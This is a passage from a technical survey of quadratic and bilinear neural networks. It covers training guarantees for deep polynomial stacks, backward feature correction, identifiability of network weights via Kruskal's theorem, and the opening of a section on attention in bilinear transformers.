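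However, the tree does not help produce an explanation that a person can read. Someone who wants to know which words make a model predict "was" still needs to find the terms that matter, and the algebra does not guarantee that there are only a few. Greenblatt's experience suggests that there may be many. He found many separate heuristics, including one that depended on capitalisation, along with second- and third-order corrections to simple sums over words. He saw no easy way to write them down and no obvious way to reproduce the model's behaviour except by training another model.

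He also doubts that terms of a given order are the right units for an explanation, because they may not match how models work. If he is right, faster algorithms for handling the terms would not solve the problem. But Greenblatt says he made many mistakes in this research and that results from such small models may not fully transfer to larger ones. Because Redwood never published the work, outsiders cannot tell how much of the difficulty came from the models and how much from the method.

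## Training guarantees for deep quadratic networks

Du and Lee justify studying squared hidden units partly by noting that stacks of quadratic networks can simulate higher-degree polynomials and even networks with sigmoid units. However, their training theorem covers only a single network. Its proof requires that the loss be convex in the matrix S and that a wide layer can represent every S that might be needed. The proof does not extend to a stack because, although the loss is still convex in the polynomial's coefficients, the weights can produce only some combinations of coefficients.

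Theorists have avoided this problem in two ways. Some widen the connection between the layers until the network can compute every polynomial of its degree. Others assume that the labels come from a particular kind of deep function and the inputs from a Gaussian-like distribution, then analyze training from start to finish.

### Why the proof stops at the second layer

If the first layer in a stack of two bilinear layers without biases or residual connections passes only one number to the second, that number is a quadratic function q(x). The second layer can only square it and multiply by a constant a, so the stack computes a·q(x)². It can compute x₁⁴ (with q = x₁²) or x₂⁴ (with q = x₂²), but not their sum. For a(αx₁² + βx₁x₂ + γx₂²)² to equal x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, α and γ must both be nonzero. Then β must be zero because the sum has no x₁³x₂ term, but this leaves the unwanted term 2aαγx₁²x₂².

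The functions that a single wide layer can compute form a linear space, so the layer can also compute the sum of any two of them. This stack can compute x₁⁴ and x₂⁴ but not their average, so its functions do not form a convex set. A convex loss can therefore have several separate minima, as it can for a single layer that is too narrow.

A small data set shows how training can get stuck. It has ten copies each of three inputs and one copy of a fourth:

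| Input | Copies | Label | q at the solution | q at the bad minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 10 | 16 | −4 | −4 |
| (1, 1) | 10 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 16 | 4 | 0 |

With a = 1, the function q = 5x₁² − 3x₁x₂ − 4x₂² fits all 31 examples exactly. The function q = 5x₁² + x₁x₂ − 4x₂² fits the first thirty, but on the last one the stack outputs 0 instead of 16, so the sum of squared errors is 256. Suppose a small change to the weights changes q by s, t and u at the first three inputs. Then q changes by 2s + 2t − u at the fourth, and the sum of squared errors becomes approximately

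256 + 1000s² + 640t² + 160u² − 32(2s + 2t − u)²

This is larger than 256 unless s, t and u are all zero. Changing a slightly has the same effect as rescaling q, so it does not help either. The stack is therefore at a spurious local minimum.

This happens because squaring removes the sign of q. At (1, 1), q = 2 and q = −2 both give the correct output of 4, but only −2 is compatible with the last example. Moving q(1, 1) from 2 to −2 by changing only the x₁x₂ term takes it through zero, where the errors on ten examples outweigh the gain on one.

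Adding hidden units to either layer does not remove this minimum, because the first layer still passes only one number to the second. Giving the first layer a second output removes it. If this output computes εx₁x₂ and the second layer adds its square, the sum of squared errors is 256 − 32ε² + 11ε⁴, which is below 256 for small nonzero ε. The relevant width is therefore the number of outputs between the layers, which in a transformer is the width of the residual stream.

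If the first layer has d(d+1)/2 outputs, it can pass on every product xᵢxⱼ. Any polynomial whose terms all have degree 4 is a quadratic function of these products, so the stack can compute every such polynomial. This raises the width condition from order d to order d². For d = 512 inputs, the first layer needs 131,328 outputs.

Somewhat fewer outputs might be enough, but the number would still be on the order of d². A first layer with k outputs computes k quadratic functions with 131,328 coefficients each. Of all these coefficients, k(k − 1)/2 are redundant, because the second layer can undo a rotation of its inputs. For the rest to be as numerous as the 2.9 billion coefficients of a general quartic, k must be at least about 24,300, compared with 512 in the transformer of Pearce and colleagues.

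Width between the layers is not enough to prove that training succeeds. Suppose the second layer has one output and at least as many hidden units as inputs. The theorem for a single bilinear layer then applies to it, with the first layer's outputs as its data. If those outputs span all quadratic functions, every local minimum is the best possible quartic. Otherwise, the theorem shows only that the second layer is optimal for those outputs. A full proof therefore also has to show that the first layer does not get stuck with outputs that fail to span all quadratic functions.

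Some bad minima remain at any width. Kazemipour and colleagues give a one-layer example with zero hidden weights and negative output weights. It also applies to the last layer of a stack of squared units, whatever the earlier layers compute.

### Stacks wide enough for every polynomial

Kazemipour and colleagues give a landscape theorem for stacks of any depth. Each layer squares its hidden units and then applies a linear map, so it has the same form as a multi-output layer in the one-layer theory. The stack has a single final output and no residual connections. For this theorem, they add a penalty that keeps each layer's outputs from becoming linearly dependent, instead of the multiple of |x|² they use to rule out bad minima in single layers.

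Each layer has a matrix Q whose columns are the flattened interaction matrices of the layer's outputs. The penalty for the layer is a large constant times ‖QQᵀ − I‖², which is zero only if the rows of Q are perpendicular unit vectors. By the theorem, every stationary point of the penalised squared loss is a global minimum or has a direction in which the loss curves downward, whatever the inputs and labels.

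The proof works by induction. Given enough width, the layers above the first can compute any polynomial of their degree in the first layer's outputs, so one can treat them as a single large matrix M. The whole network is then a quadratic network with M in the middle, and the one-layer argument applies if Q has full rank for the first layer.

This last step has a gap, so the proof as written does not establish the theorem. For two layers and d inputs, the theorem gives the first layer d² outputs, and the proof requires Q to have rank d². But the columns of Q are symmetric d × d matrices, which span at most d(d+1)/2 dimensions, so Q can never have this rank and the penalty can never be zero. With three layers, the required rank rises to d⁴ while the limit remains d(d+1)/2. It is probably enough for the columns of Q to span the symmetric matrices, at least for two layers.

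Even if one accepts the theorem, its widths are far from those of a transformer. In a stack of L layers, layer l must have d^(2^(L−l)) outputs. The number of hidden units in a layer is its number of inputs times its number of outputs, because the one-layer theorem for several outputs needs that many. With 512 inputs, this gives the following widths for the first layer:

| Layers in the stack | Outputs of the first layer | Hidden units of the first layer |
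|---|---|---|
| 2 | 262,144 | about 134 million |
| 3 | about 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | about 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| 6 | about 5 × 10⁸⁶ | about 3 × 10⁸⁹ |

Kazemipour and colleagues call the required growth in width "prohibitive in real-world applications" and point out that training a stack this wide amounts to linear regression on all products of 2^L input entries. The theorem thus covers stacks only at widths where stacking saves nothing over fitting every coefficient of the polynomial directly.

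Their experiments suggest that stacks much narrower than the theorem requires also train well. They trained two-layer stacks with Adam and the penalty, on labels from a random quartic and on labels unrelated to the inputs. With nine inputs, the theorem requires 81 outputs from the first layer, but training reached the global minimum with far fewer. The same happened when the task was to distinguish two similar handwritten digits, 4 and 7 or 3 and 8, from eleven numbers per image, where the theorem requires 121 outputs. They write that their theory does not explain this, and report that training also succeeded without the penalty.

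These observations are useful, but the problems are tiny. A quartic in eleven variables has only 1,001 coefficients, and there were about 1,500 training images to determine them. With so few variables, a stack much narrower than the theorem requires can still represent almost every quartic. This is no longer possible with 512 inputs and 512 outputs between the layers.

### Skip connections in the theorem of Allen-Zhu and Li

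A residual connection changes training even when all weights are close to zero. If the weights have size ε, a bilinear layer without biases gives an output of order ε³, because it multiplies three weights. A plain stack of two such layers gives an output of order ε⁹, and a stack of six gives ε¹⁸⁹, so the loss is almost perfectly flat around zero. With a residual stream, each block also adds its output directly to the final result, so the leading change to the output is of order ε³ at any depth.

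In *Backward Feature Correction*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove that a deep quadratic network with skip connections can learn certain functions efficiently. A skip connection lets a layer read from earlier layers than the one just before it. Their result concerns the whole course of training and the error on new inputs, not just the shape of the loss surface. In their network, layer ℓ computes

G_ℓ = σ(Σⱼ W_ℓj Gⱼ)

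where σ squares every entry and j runs over the earlier layers from which layer ℓ reads. G₀ is the input, and G₁ is the vector of its squared entries minus their averages. The network's output is the sum of all entries of G₂, G₃ and so on up to G_L, with the entries of G_ℓ multiplied by a number α_ℓ. Layer ℓ has degree 2^ℓ.

The labels come from a target network of the same form, which must satisfy several conditions:

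- Its layers become rapidly narrower with depth. In the informal summary, layer ℓ has about d^(1/2^ℓ) units, which for 512 inputs means about 5 in layer 2 and 2 in layer 3.
- Each layer contributes much less to the output than the one below it. Allen-Zhu and Li call this the information gap. The ratio α_(ℓ+1)/α_ℓ has to shrink as a power of d.
- The depth L grows more slowly than log log d, so that a polynomial of degree 2^L does not produce enormous values.
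- The singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how much it stretches different directions, are neither very large nor very small.
- Layer ℓ reads from layer ℓ − 1 and from at least one layer before ℓ − 2, but not from layer ℓ − 2 itself.

The inputs must be Gaussian or come from certain mixtures of Gaussians, with variances that do not differ too much between directions. Under these conditions, a variant of stochastic gradient descent learns the target to any accuracy ε with probability at least 0.99. The number of examples and the running time are at most polynomial in d/ε, even though the degree of the target grows with d.

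Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that simpler methods need far more examples or time. For linear regression on any features chosen in advance, one or the other must grow as d to a power proportional to 2^L. The same holds for kernel methods, which are a form of such regression, and for two-layer networks whose hidden units have degree up to 2^L. This also limits the usefulness of very wide stacks like those of Kazemipour and colleagues. Such a stack may have no bad minima, but if it amounts to regression on all products of 2^L entries, it needs far too many examples to do well on new inputs.

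### How higher layers correct lower ones

It might seem that one could train the layers one at a time, starting from the bottom. Allen-Zhu and Li explain why this fails with the target

x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + α[(x₁⁴ + x₃)² + (x₂⁴ + x₄)²]

where α is small, for example 0.1. The lower trainable layer can only compute polynomials of degree 4. Ideally it would learn x₁⁴ and x₂⁴ and leave the bracket, which has degree 8, to the upper layer.

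One difficulty is that the lower layer may learn the right sum from the wrong parts, since

x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = ⅕(x₁² + 2x₂²)² + ⅕(2x₁² − x₂²)²

The two squares on the right fit the lower part of the target perfectly, but no quadratic function of x₃, x₄ and these two squares gives the bracket. Extra hidden units solve this problem by letting the layer learn three or more squares of the form (ax₁² + bx₂²)² with random coefficients a and b. Both x₁⁴ and x₂⁴ are then weighted sums of these squares, so the upper layer can recover the parts it needs. The extra width here gives the next layer suitable inputs, whereas in the one-layer theorems it removes bad minima from the widened layer itself.

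The other difficulty is overfitting. If the lower layer trains alone, it tries to fit part of the bracket as well. For some input distributions the best it can do is

(x₁² + αx₃²)² + (x₂² + αx₄²)²

so its features are wrong by an amount of order α. If its weights then stay fixed, every later layer has to work with these errors.

Training both layers together reduces the errors step by step. The upper layer builds its approximation of the bracket from features with an error of order α, but this approximation is multiplied by α in the output, so the error there is only of order α². The part of the target that the lower layer cannot fit has therefore shrunk from order α to order α². As a result, training distorts the lower layer's features less, and their error also falls to order α². The upper layer then receives better features, and the cycle repeats. With α = 0.1, the errors shrink roughly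 from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction, and it explains why they need the information gap, since the errors would not shrink from one round to the next if α were close to 1.

A low training error does not by itself show that a network has learned the right features. Allen-Zhu and Li note that other networks may have the same low error but quite different features. Their proof that training avoids such networks depends on the path that gradient descent takes, so it provides little evidence about other optimisers.

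They also tested the idea on a 34-layer residual network with ordinary hidden units, trained to classify small photographs into 100 classes. Accuracy was 69.8 percent when they trained the first nine layers alone, froze them and then trained the rest, compared with 79.3 percent when all layers trained together. When they froze only the first of the nine layers and kept training the other eight, accuracy was 79.9 percent. The correction was small, with an average correlation of 0.965 between the weight vectors in the first nine layers before and after it. This supports the explanation for image classifiers, although these networks were neither quadratic nor covered by the theorem.

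The information gap is also plausible for images. On an easier task with ten classes, a network with two hidden layers classifies more than 75 percent of the photographs correctly, and increasing the depth from seven to eight adds less than one percentage point. Allen-Zhu and Li cite their earlier experiments, in which training failed without the gap even though a deep network had generated the labels. If next-token prediction depends on deep layers much more than image classification does, requiring the gap would be a serious limitation for language models.

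### What separates the theorem from a bilinear transformer

This is the deep-network result closest to the MLPs of a bilinear transformer. It covers squared units, more than two layers and skip connections, and it trains the lower layers along with the higher ones. It also allows labels that no target network fits exactly, and the error can then approach that of the best target network. A version for two classes uses cross-entropy, but it assumes that the input contains an additional Gaussian coordinate that shifts the boundary between the classes.

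The remaining differences are large. Each transformer block reads the sum of everything before it, including the output of the block two steps back, but the theorem excludes direct connections from two layers back. The proof compares the learner with the target one degree at a time, starting from the highest, and uses this restriction to separate the contributions of different layers. The theorem also gives each connection its own weight matrix, whereas all the outputs in a residual stream share the same 512 dimensions and each block applies a single set of matrices to their sum.

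The training method also differs from ordinary gradient descent. It adds layers in stages, replaces the square with a function that levels off for very large inputs, and uses penalties to tie a wide version of each layer to a narrow one. A matrix decomposition provides each new layer's starting weights. Allen-Zhu and Li regard these changes as conveniences for the proof, and in their experiments adding layers in stages made almost no difference compared with training all layers from the start. The method also requires knowing the numbers α_ℓ and the pattern of connections, or finding them by trying many combinations.

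The limit on width is a more serious problem. The theorem in the main text is stricter than the informal summary. Even with the smallest constants it allows, it limits layer 2 of the target to d^(1/81) units, where d is the number of entries in the input. Two units would require an input with about 2.4 × 10²⁴ entries. With 512 entries, each layer of the target could have only one unit. A more general version in the appendix has more adjustable parameters, but the theorem is clearly about how the difficulty grows with d, not about networks of a particular size.

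The assumptions about the inputs don't fit text either. The proof allows variances to differ between directions only by a constant factor, but the variances of language-model activations often fall as a power law. The proof also requires the inputs to vary along every combination of products up to degree 2^L, which rules out activations that all lie in a smaller subspace.

### Learning a hidden quadratic feature

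Another line of work studies networks with two hidden layers, which theorists call three-layer networks. These correspond to two MLP blocks in a transformer. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang, Nichani and Lee, 2023) considers targets of the form g(p(x)), where p is a hidden polynomial feature of the input and g is a polynomial in one variable. In the simplest case, p(x) = xᵀAx is quadratic and the inputs are standard Gaussian. No information gap is necessary.

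The network uses a wide hidden layer to compute a single number z from the input. A residual connection then adds z to the output of a second hidden layer, which takes z as its input. The first stage of training changes only the output weights of the first hidden layer, leaving its hidden weights at their random starting values, and the second stage changes only the output weights of the second hidden layer. The loss is convex in each stage because the output depends linearly on the weights being trained.

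When p is quadratic, the first hidden layer also has degree 2 and more than d² units. Its random units span all quadratic functions, so the first stage is ordinary regression on the products xᵢxⱼ, which finds the quadratic function closest to the target. The key step in the proof is showing that this function is close to a multiple of p.

The proof assumes that A has trace zero, that the squares of its entries sum to one, and that its eigenvalues are at most of order 1/√d in absolute value. The feature p is then a sum of many small independent terms, so it is roughly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Any quadratic function uncorrelated with p is nearly independent of p, and hence nearly uncorrelated with g(p). The quadratic part of g(p) is therefore approximately p multiplied by the average slope of g over Gaussian inputs. The eigenvalue bound excludes features that depend on only a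 few directions, such as x₁x₂ in 512 dimensions. These are the features an interpretability researcher would find easiest to read.

The average slope of g must not be zero, which rules out a plain stack of two quadratic layers with one number between them. There, g(z) = az², and its slope 2az averages to zero because z is as often negative as positive. Squaring discards the sign of z, as in the data set with 31 examples, so the best quadratic fit contains almost no information about the feature. With a residual connection, g(z) = z + az² has an average slope of 1, so the first stage of training can detect the hidden feature.

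Training needs slightly more than d² examples, the same order as learning p directly. A kernel method that treats g(p(x)) as a general polynomial of degree 4 needs on the order of d⁴. For d = 512, ignoring constants, this is about 262,000 examples compared with 69 billion.

Wang and colleagues improve on *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2023), whose method needs about d⁴ examples to learn a quadratic feature. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the method's first stage, which takes a single large gradient step whose component along the feature has size only about d⁻². Sampling error shrinks as 1/√n with n examples, so it falls below this level only when n is around d⁴. Taking many steps instead lets the network fit the feature completely. The earlier theorem allows a somewhat larger class of functions g.

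The second hidden layer uses ReLU, so the theorem does not cover a fully quadratic network. When g has degree 2, squared units could probably replace the ReLU units, because the second stage is then a regression on z and z². The fixed hidden weights are a more serious limitation, because in a bilinear transformer the matrices L and R change throughout training, and the layers are far too narrow for random hidden units to span all quadratic functions.

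A transformer block also passes on 512 numbers rather than a single hidden feature. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks* (2024) extends the approach to r quadratic features and a function g of all of them. The first gradient step needs about d⁴ examples to recover the space that the features span. If g is a polynomial of degree k, the number of examples then needed to learn it grows as r to a power proportional to k and does not depend on d. One can reuse the learned features for another g. The layers are still trained one after the other.

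*The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) analyses targets with several levels of structure, each depending on fewer dimensions than the one before. Its main theorem shows that gradient descent reduces a problem in many dimensions to a sequence of problems in fewer dimensions, and that a deep network needs far fewer examples than a shallow one. The analysis again assumes Gaussian inputs in the limit of many dimensions, so it helps explain why depth can be useful but does not cover activations computed from text.

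Layer-by-layer training may be needed mainly for the proofs. Wang and colleagues also trained all the weights of their network at once with Adam. They used a hidden feature of degree 3, cubed units in the first layer and d Gaussian inputs, with d between 16 and 40. The network learned the target from roughly d³ examples, as the theorem for layer-by-layer training predicts. With more examples, the correlation between the learned feature and the true one approached 1.

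## Recovering the weights of a deep polynomial network from its function

When a researcher says that a hidden unit of a trained network responds to the loop in a handwritten 6, she relies on identifiability. Without it, training could just as well have produced a network that computes the same function with different hidden units.

Identifiability carries over from shallow to deep networks under much milder conditions than the training guarantees do. In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) prove that identifiability can be checked two layers at a time. Their networks alternate linear maps with a step that raises every entry to a fixed power r, so for r = 2 they are stacks of two-layer quadratic networks with many outputs. The results hold for all weights except a set of zero volume in the space of weights.

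### How a second output fixes the hidden units

A quadratic network with one output and more than one hidden unit is never identifiable, because rotating its hidden units into each other leaves its function unchanged. With 100 inputs and five hidden units, the network has 500 free weights after discounting the rescaling of each unit, but the set of functions it can compute has only 490 dimensions. The ten missing dimensions correspond to the rotations among the five units.

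*The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties* (Massarenti and Mella, 2025) lists all one-output, two-layer networks whose set of functions has fewer dimensions than a count of weights and coefficients suggests. With squared activations, this happens at every width from 2 to one less than the number of inputs, but it happens in only four cases across all higher powers. The list comes from a theorem whose proof Alexander and Hirschowitz completed in 1995, according to *On the Alexander-Hirschowitz Theorem*.

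A second output can remove the freedom to rotate the units. The output x₁² + x₂² equals u² + v², where u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, so the network can compute it with either pair of units. Suppose the network also has to compute x₁² + 2x₂². This equals (3/2)(u² + v²) − uv, and no weighted sum of u² and v² produces the term uv, so only the units x₁ and x₂ can compute both outputs.

The same idea gives a method for finding the weights. Suppose there are as many hidden units as inputs, with the hidden weight vectors as the rows of an invertible matrix W. The two outputs have the symmetric matrices S₁ = WᵀΛ₁W and S₂ = WᵀΛ₂W, where Λ₁ and Λ₂ are diagonal and contain the output weights. If no output weight is zero, then

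S₁⁻¹S₂ = W⁻¹(Λ₁⁻¹Λ₂)W

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the columns of W⁻¹. If the eigenvalues are all different, the eigenvectors determine W up to the order and scale of its rows.

More outputs thus help identifiability, although they break the usual training proof. Greater width helps training but hurts identifiability. Venturi and colleagues rule out spurious valleys for any number of outputs when the layer is wide enough, but at that width the squared units span all quadratic functions. One can then change the hidden weights almost arbitrarily and restore the function by adjusting the output weights, so no layer of squared units wide enough for their general theorem is identifiable.

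### Kruskal's theorem

For layers narrower or wider than those in the eigenvector method, the main tool is a theorem about CP decompositions. The decomposition for a layer of squared units has terms Aᵢₕwₕⱼwₕₖ, so two of its three factors are equal. The layer is identifiable exactly when the decomposition is unique up to the order and scale of its terms.

Sums of this kind are generally not unique for matrices, since one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two factors. Kruskal gave a condition under which they are unique for tensors. It uses the Kruskal rank of a matrix, the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. The ordinary rank requires only one such set, whereas two proportional columns are enough to reduce the Kruskal rank to at most 1. *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL* (Domanov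 and De Lathauwer, 2014) states Kruskal's condition for a decomposition into m terms, which is unique if the Kruskal ranks of its three factors add up to at least 2m + 2.

For almost all matrices, the Kruskal rank is simply the smaller of the two dimensions. Usevich and colleagues use a version for tensors with more indices to cover any power r. A layer with d₀ inputs, d₁ hidden units and d₂ outputs is identifiable for almost all weights if

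r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₂, d₁)) / (min(d₁, d₀) − 1)

with at least two inputs and two hidden units. With two of everything, the right side is 2, so squaring just meets the condition. With one output, it is always greater than 2, as it has to be. Usevich and colleagues add that, within this bound, standard tensor algorithms can recover the weights in polynomial time.

### From two layers to many

By the localisation theorem, a deep network is finitely identifiable if every two-layer block in it is, where a block is a hidden layer together with the linear maps on either side of it. For this test, the block's number of inputs is the width of the narrowest layer up to the block's input, including the network's input, which may be smaller than the block's actual number of inputs.

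The proof reduces the question to the rank of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the polynomial's coefficients with respect to the weights. Rescaling a hidden unit never changes the polynomial, so the rank is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. A network is finitely identifiable exactly when the rank equals this bound for almost all weights. If the rank equals the bound at a single point, it does so for almost all weights, because it can only be lower on a set of zero volume.

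Usevich and colleagues therefore look for one convenient choice of weights. If the narrowest layer so far has width m, they let the lower layers pass on m of the inputs without mixing them. Each layer raises these inputs to a power, so the last block receives x₁ᴿ, …, xₘᴿ for some R. This block behaves much like a shallow network with m inputs, which is already known to be identifiable. Adding one layer at a time extends the result to any depth.

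The reduction to m inputs is necessary. An earlier version of the paper claimed that a deep network is identifiable if and only if each block is identifiable with its actual number of inputs. An appendix to the corrected version gives a counterexample with widths 2, 3, 3 and 1 and cubed hidden units. Both blocks are identifiable, and the network has 12 free weights after rescaling. It computes a polynomial in two variables whose terms all have degree 9. Such a polynomial has only ten coefficients, which are too few to determine 12 weights. The "only if" half of the claim was correct, because if the weights of any block are not determined, neither are those of the whole network.

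The theorem guarantees only finite identifiability because the rank of the Jacobian concerns small changes. It rules out continuous families of solutions, but a completely different set of weights could still compute the same function. This does happen for special weights. Consider the outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². One network squares x₁ and x₂, forms the sum and difference of the squares, and squares these. Another begins with (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², which it combines into x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂. It squares these two and obtains the second output from

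(x₁² − x₂²)² = (x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)²

The first network appears to examine each input separately, while the second appears to compare them. In both networks, each block on its own is unique. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that, for almost all weights, such coincidences do not occur, but they have no proof for deep networks.

### Activation thresholds and the conjecture about narrowing networks

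Earlier work approached the same question through geometry. The neurovariety of an architecture is the set of all polynomials it can compute, plus any others needed to make the set definable by polynomial equations. Its dimension is the number of independent directions in which the function can change. The network is finitely identifiable if this dimension equals the number of weights minus the number of independent rescalings. If the dimension is smaller, some weights are redundant.

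*Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) proves that every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have at least two units has an activation degree threshold, a power above which the neurovariety always has the expected dimension. The proof uses the fact that sufficiently high powers of polynomials are linearly independent unless two of the polynomials are proportional. Squares can be linearly dependent even when no two of the polynomials are proportional, as the identity in the last example shows.

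Their general bound on the threshold is 6m² − 6m + 1, where m is one less than twice the largest hidden width. For a hidden width of 2,048, that is about 100 million. Usevich and colleagues reduced the sufficient power to one less than twice the width, or 4,095. Massarenti and Mella later proved that under the same linear bound, networks with at least two outputs are identifiable, not merely narrowed to a finite number of alternatives. Squaring falls below all of these bounds when a layer has two or more hidden units.

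Finkel and colleagues showed that squaring is enough when all layers, including the input and output, have the same width. They set every weight matrix to the identity, so that the network only raises each input to a high power, and proved that the only other weights with this function come from reordering and rescaling. One such point is again enough to establish finite identifiability for almost all weights. They conjectured that the result also holds for networks whose layers never become wider. Usevich and colleagues proved this by applying the localisation theorem to blocks that satisfy Kruskal's condition. A stack of squared layers with widths 512, 256, 64 and 10 is therefore finitely identifiable.

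### The hidden width of a transformer

A transformer's MLPs do not have this shape, because their hidden layers are usually several times wider than the residual stream. With 512 inputs, 512 outputs and d₁ hidden units that square their inputs, Kruskal's condition requires (2d₁ − 512)/511 to be at most 2, which limits d₁ to 767. Appending a constant input to include biases gives the same limit. With 2,048 hidden units the ratio is about 7.01, so the condition would hold only if the units raised their inputs to at least the eighth power.

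Failing this condition does not show that a layer is not identifiable. Domanov and De Lathauwer study exactly the case of squared units and prove uniqueness for almost all weights at larger widths. When the numbers of inputs and outputs are both d and there are at least d hidden units, their bound is

d₁ ≤ (4d + 1 − √(16d + 1)) / 2

For d = 512 this allows 979 hidden units. There is also an upper limit, because the weights cannot be identifiable if they outnumber the coefficients. Each squared unit has 1,023 free weights after accounting for rescaling, and 512 quadratic functions have about 67.2 million coefficients in total, so the limit is 65,728 units.

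| Squared hidden units, with 512 inputs and 512 outputs | Identifiable for almost all weights? |
|---|---|
| 512 to 767 | yes, by Kruskal's theorem |
| 768 to 979 | yes, by the bound of Domanov and De Lathauwer |
| 980 to 65,728 | neither bound applies, and the count does not rule it out |
| more than 65,728 | no, there are more free weights than coefficients |

The width 2,048 falls in the undecided range. Usevich and colleagues mention a result of Domanov and De Lathauwer that allows many more squared units, up to 130,816 for 512 inputs. But that result requires at least as many outputs as hidden units, so it does not apply to a layer that maps 2,048 hidden units back to 512 outputs.

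### Products are not ordinary pairs of squares

Usevich and colleagues consider only networks that raise their hidden units to a power, so what their theorem implies for bilinear layers has to be inferred. A bilinear unit is equivalent to two squared units, but the theorem cannot be applied to the resulting layer of twice the width, however wide it is. The two squares have output weights of opposite sign, so the matrix of output weights has pairs of proportional columns and its Kruskal rank is 1. Kruskal's condition then requires the hidden weight vectors to have a Kruskal rank greater than their number, which is impossible.

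The failure is real, because the function does not determine these squares. For any nonzero number t,

uv = ¼(tu + v/t)² − ¼(tu − v/t)²

Changing t changes both squares but not their difference. In the bilinear layer, this only multiplies a row of L by t and divides the matching row of R by t, which doesn't change the layer's function. We should therefore ask whether the function determines the rows of L and R up to reordering, rescaling and exchanging L_h with R_h.

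With one output it does not. For example,

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = (x₁ + x₃)x₂ + x₃(x₄ − x₂)

so two different pairs of bilinear units compute the same function. An interaction matrix for a single output direction therefore cannot reveal which hidden units the layer uses.

With enough outputs, the function does determine them, at least in narrow layers. Suppose the layer has r hidden units, at least r outputs and at least 2r inputs. For almost all weights, the 2r rows of L and R are linearly independent, so we can use them as coordinates y₁, y₂ and so on. The hidden units then compute y₁y₂, y₃y₄, …, and every output is a combination

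c₁y₁y₂ + c₂y₃y₄ + …

The symmetric matrix of this combination has rank equal to twice the number of nonzero coefficients. A product of two linear functions has a matrix of rank at most 2, so the only combinations that are such products are multiples of the original hidden units. For almost all weights, the columns of D are also independent, so any other set of r units that computes the same outputs must span the same space of functions and can therefore contain only multiples of the original units.

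This covers up to 256 hidden units with 512 inputs and outputs. The generalised trisecant lemma, a classical result in algebraic geometry, extends it to 512 hidden units for almost all weights. With 2,048 hidden units and 512 outputs, the outputs no longer span the space of the hidden products, so the argument no longer applies. There are still far more coefficients than free weights, but one-output quadratic networks show that this does not guarantee that the weights can be recovered.

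In small models, the count can show that the hidden units are not identifiable. A bilinear layer with as many outputs as inputs and four times as many hidden units has more free weights than coefficients when it has at most 22 inputs, so its hidden units are not identifiable. With 23 or more inputs, the count no longer rules out identifiability. The hidden units of a toy model may therefore be unidentifiable even if those of a larger model with the same proportions are identifiable.

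Theorems on CP decompositions do not apply directly to the matrices D, L and R, because the theorems require a known tensor and the layer's function does not determine the raw tensor built from these matrices. Domanov and De Lathauwer cite a result by which almost all tensors with 512 entries in each direction and at most 65,536 terms have a unique decomposition. This includes the raw tensor of a layer with 2,048 hidden units. But exchanging L_h and R_h in a single unit usually changes this tensor and never changes the output. The function determines only the symmetric part of the tensor, which is a sum of terms that each combine a vector with a matrix of rank 2. Such a sum is called a block-term decomposition and needs its own uniqueness results.

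### Narrow connections, residual sums and normalisation

Stacking wide layers along a narrow stream creates another obstacle, even with ordinary squares. If one layer ends with the matrix D and the next begins with the hidden weights W, a plain stack depends on them only through the product WD. With 2,048 hidden units in each layer and a stream of 512 numbers between them, WD is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix of rank at most 512. Such matrices have zero volume among all matrices of that size, so a theorem about almost all weights does not cover them.

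Without the bottleneck, a stack with 512 inputs, any number of hidden layers of width 2,048 and at least 2,048 final outputs would be finitely identifiable, provided that its matrices are otherwise unrestricted. This follows from the localisation theorem, because the generous bound of Domanov and De Lathauwer applies to a squared layer with 512 inputs, 2,048 hidden units and 2,048 outputs. The residual width therefore matters more here than the hidden width. If the hidden layers have at most 512 squared units, the products WD can have full rank, and the theorem for layers that never become wider may apply.

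Even if the function determines WD, it does not determine D and W separately, because replacing D with MD and W with WM⁻¹ leaves WD unchanged for any invertible 512 × 512 matrix M. This replacement also changes the second layer's interaction matrices, because the function does not fix the coordinates of that layer's input.

Residual connections probably help in this respect. Because the stream also carries the original data, one can't usually insert M without changing the function. In the earlier example with a single number, where the blocks add ah² and bh², the output is

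x + (a + b)x² + 2abx³ + a²bx⁴

If neither a nor b is zero, dividing twice the last coefficient by the one before it gives a, and the quadratic coefficient then gives b. Without the residual connections, the only coefficient would be a²b. This example suggests that terms of different degree help to recover the weights, but it does not prove this for streams with 512 entries. The localisation theorem does not cover networks with residual connections, because it assumes that each layer takes input only from the layer before it.

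The theorem does not apply to a network with normalisation, because its output is no longer a polynomial. Attention needs a separate analysis, which exists for some polynomial versions.

All these results also assume that we know the function exactly. Two trained networks usually agree only approximately, and networks that compute nearly the same function can have very different weights. For example, the earlier pair of bilinear units approximates x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ with an error of εx₃x₄. Changing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 changes the result by only 0.009x₃x₄, but it changes the output weights from ±100 to ±1,000, and no rescaling turns one pair of units into the other. So even a proof that a transformer layer is identifiable would not guarantee that two training runs with almost the same outputs end with similar hidden units.

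## Attention in bilinear transformers and its cost in performance

A quadratic network takes a single vector as its input, whereas an attention layer lets every position in a text read from other positions. To determine how much position a reads from position b, the layer multiplies x_a by a query matrix Q and x_b by a key matrix K, then takes the dot product of the results. This gives the score

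s_ab = (Qx_a)·(Kx_b) = x_aᵀAx_b, with A = QᵀK

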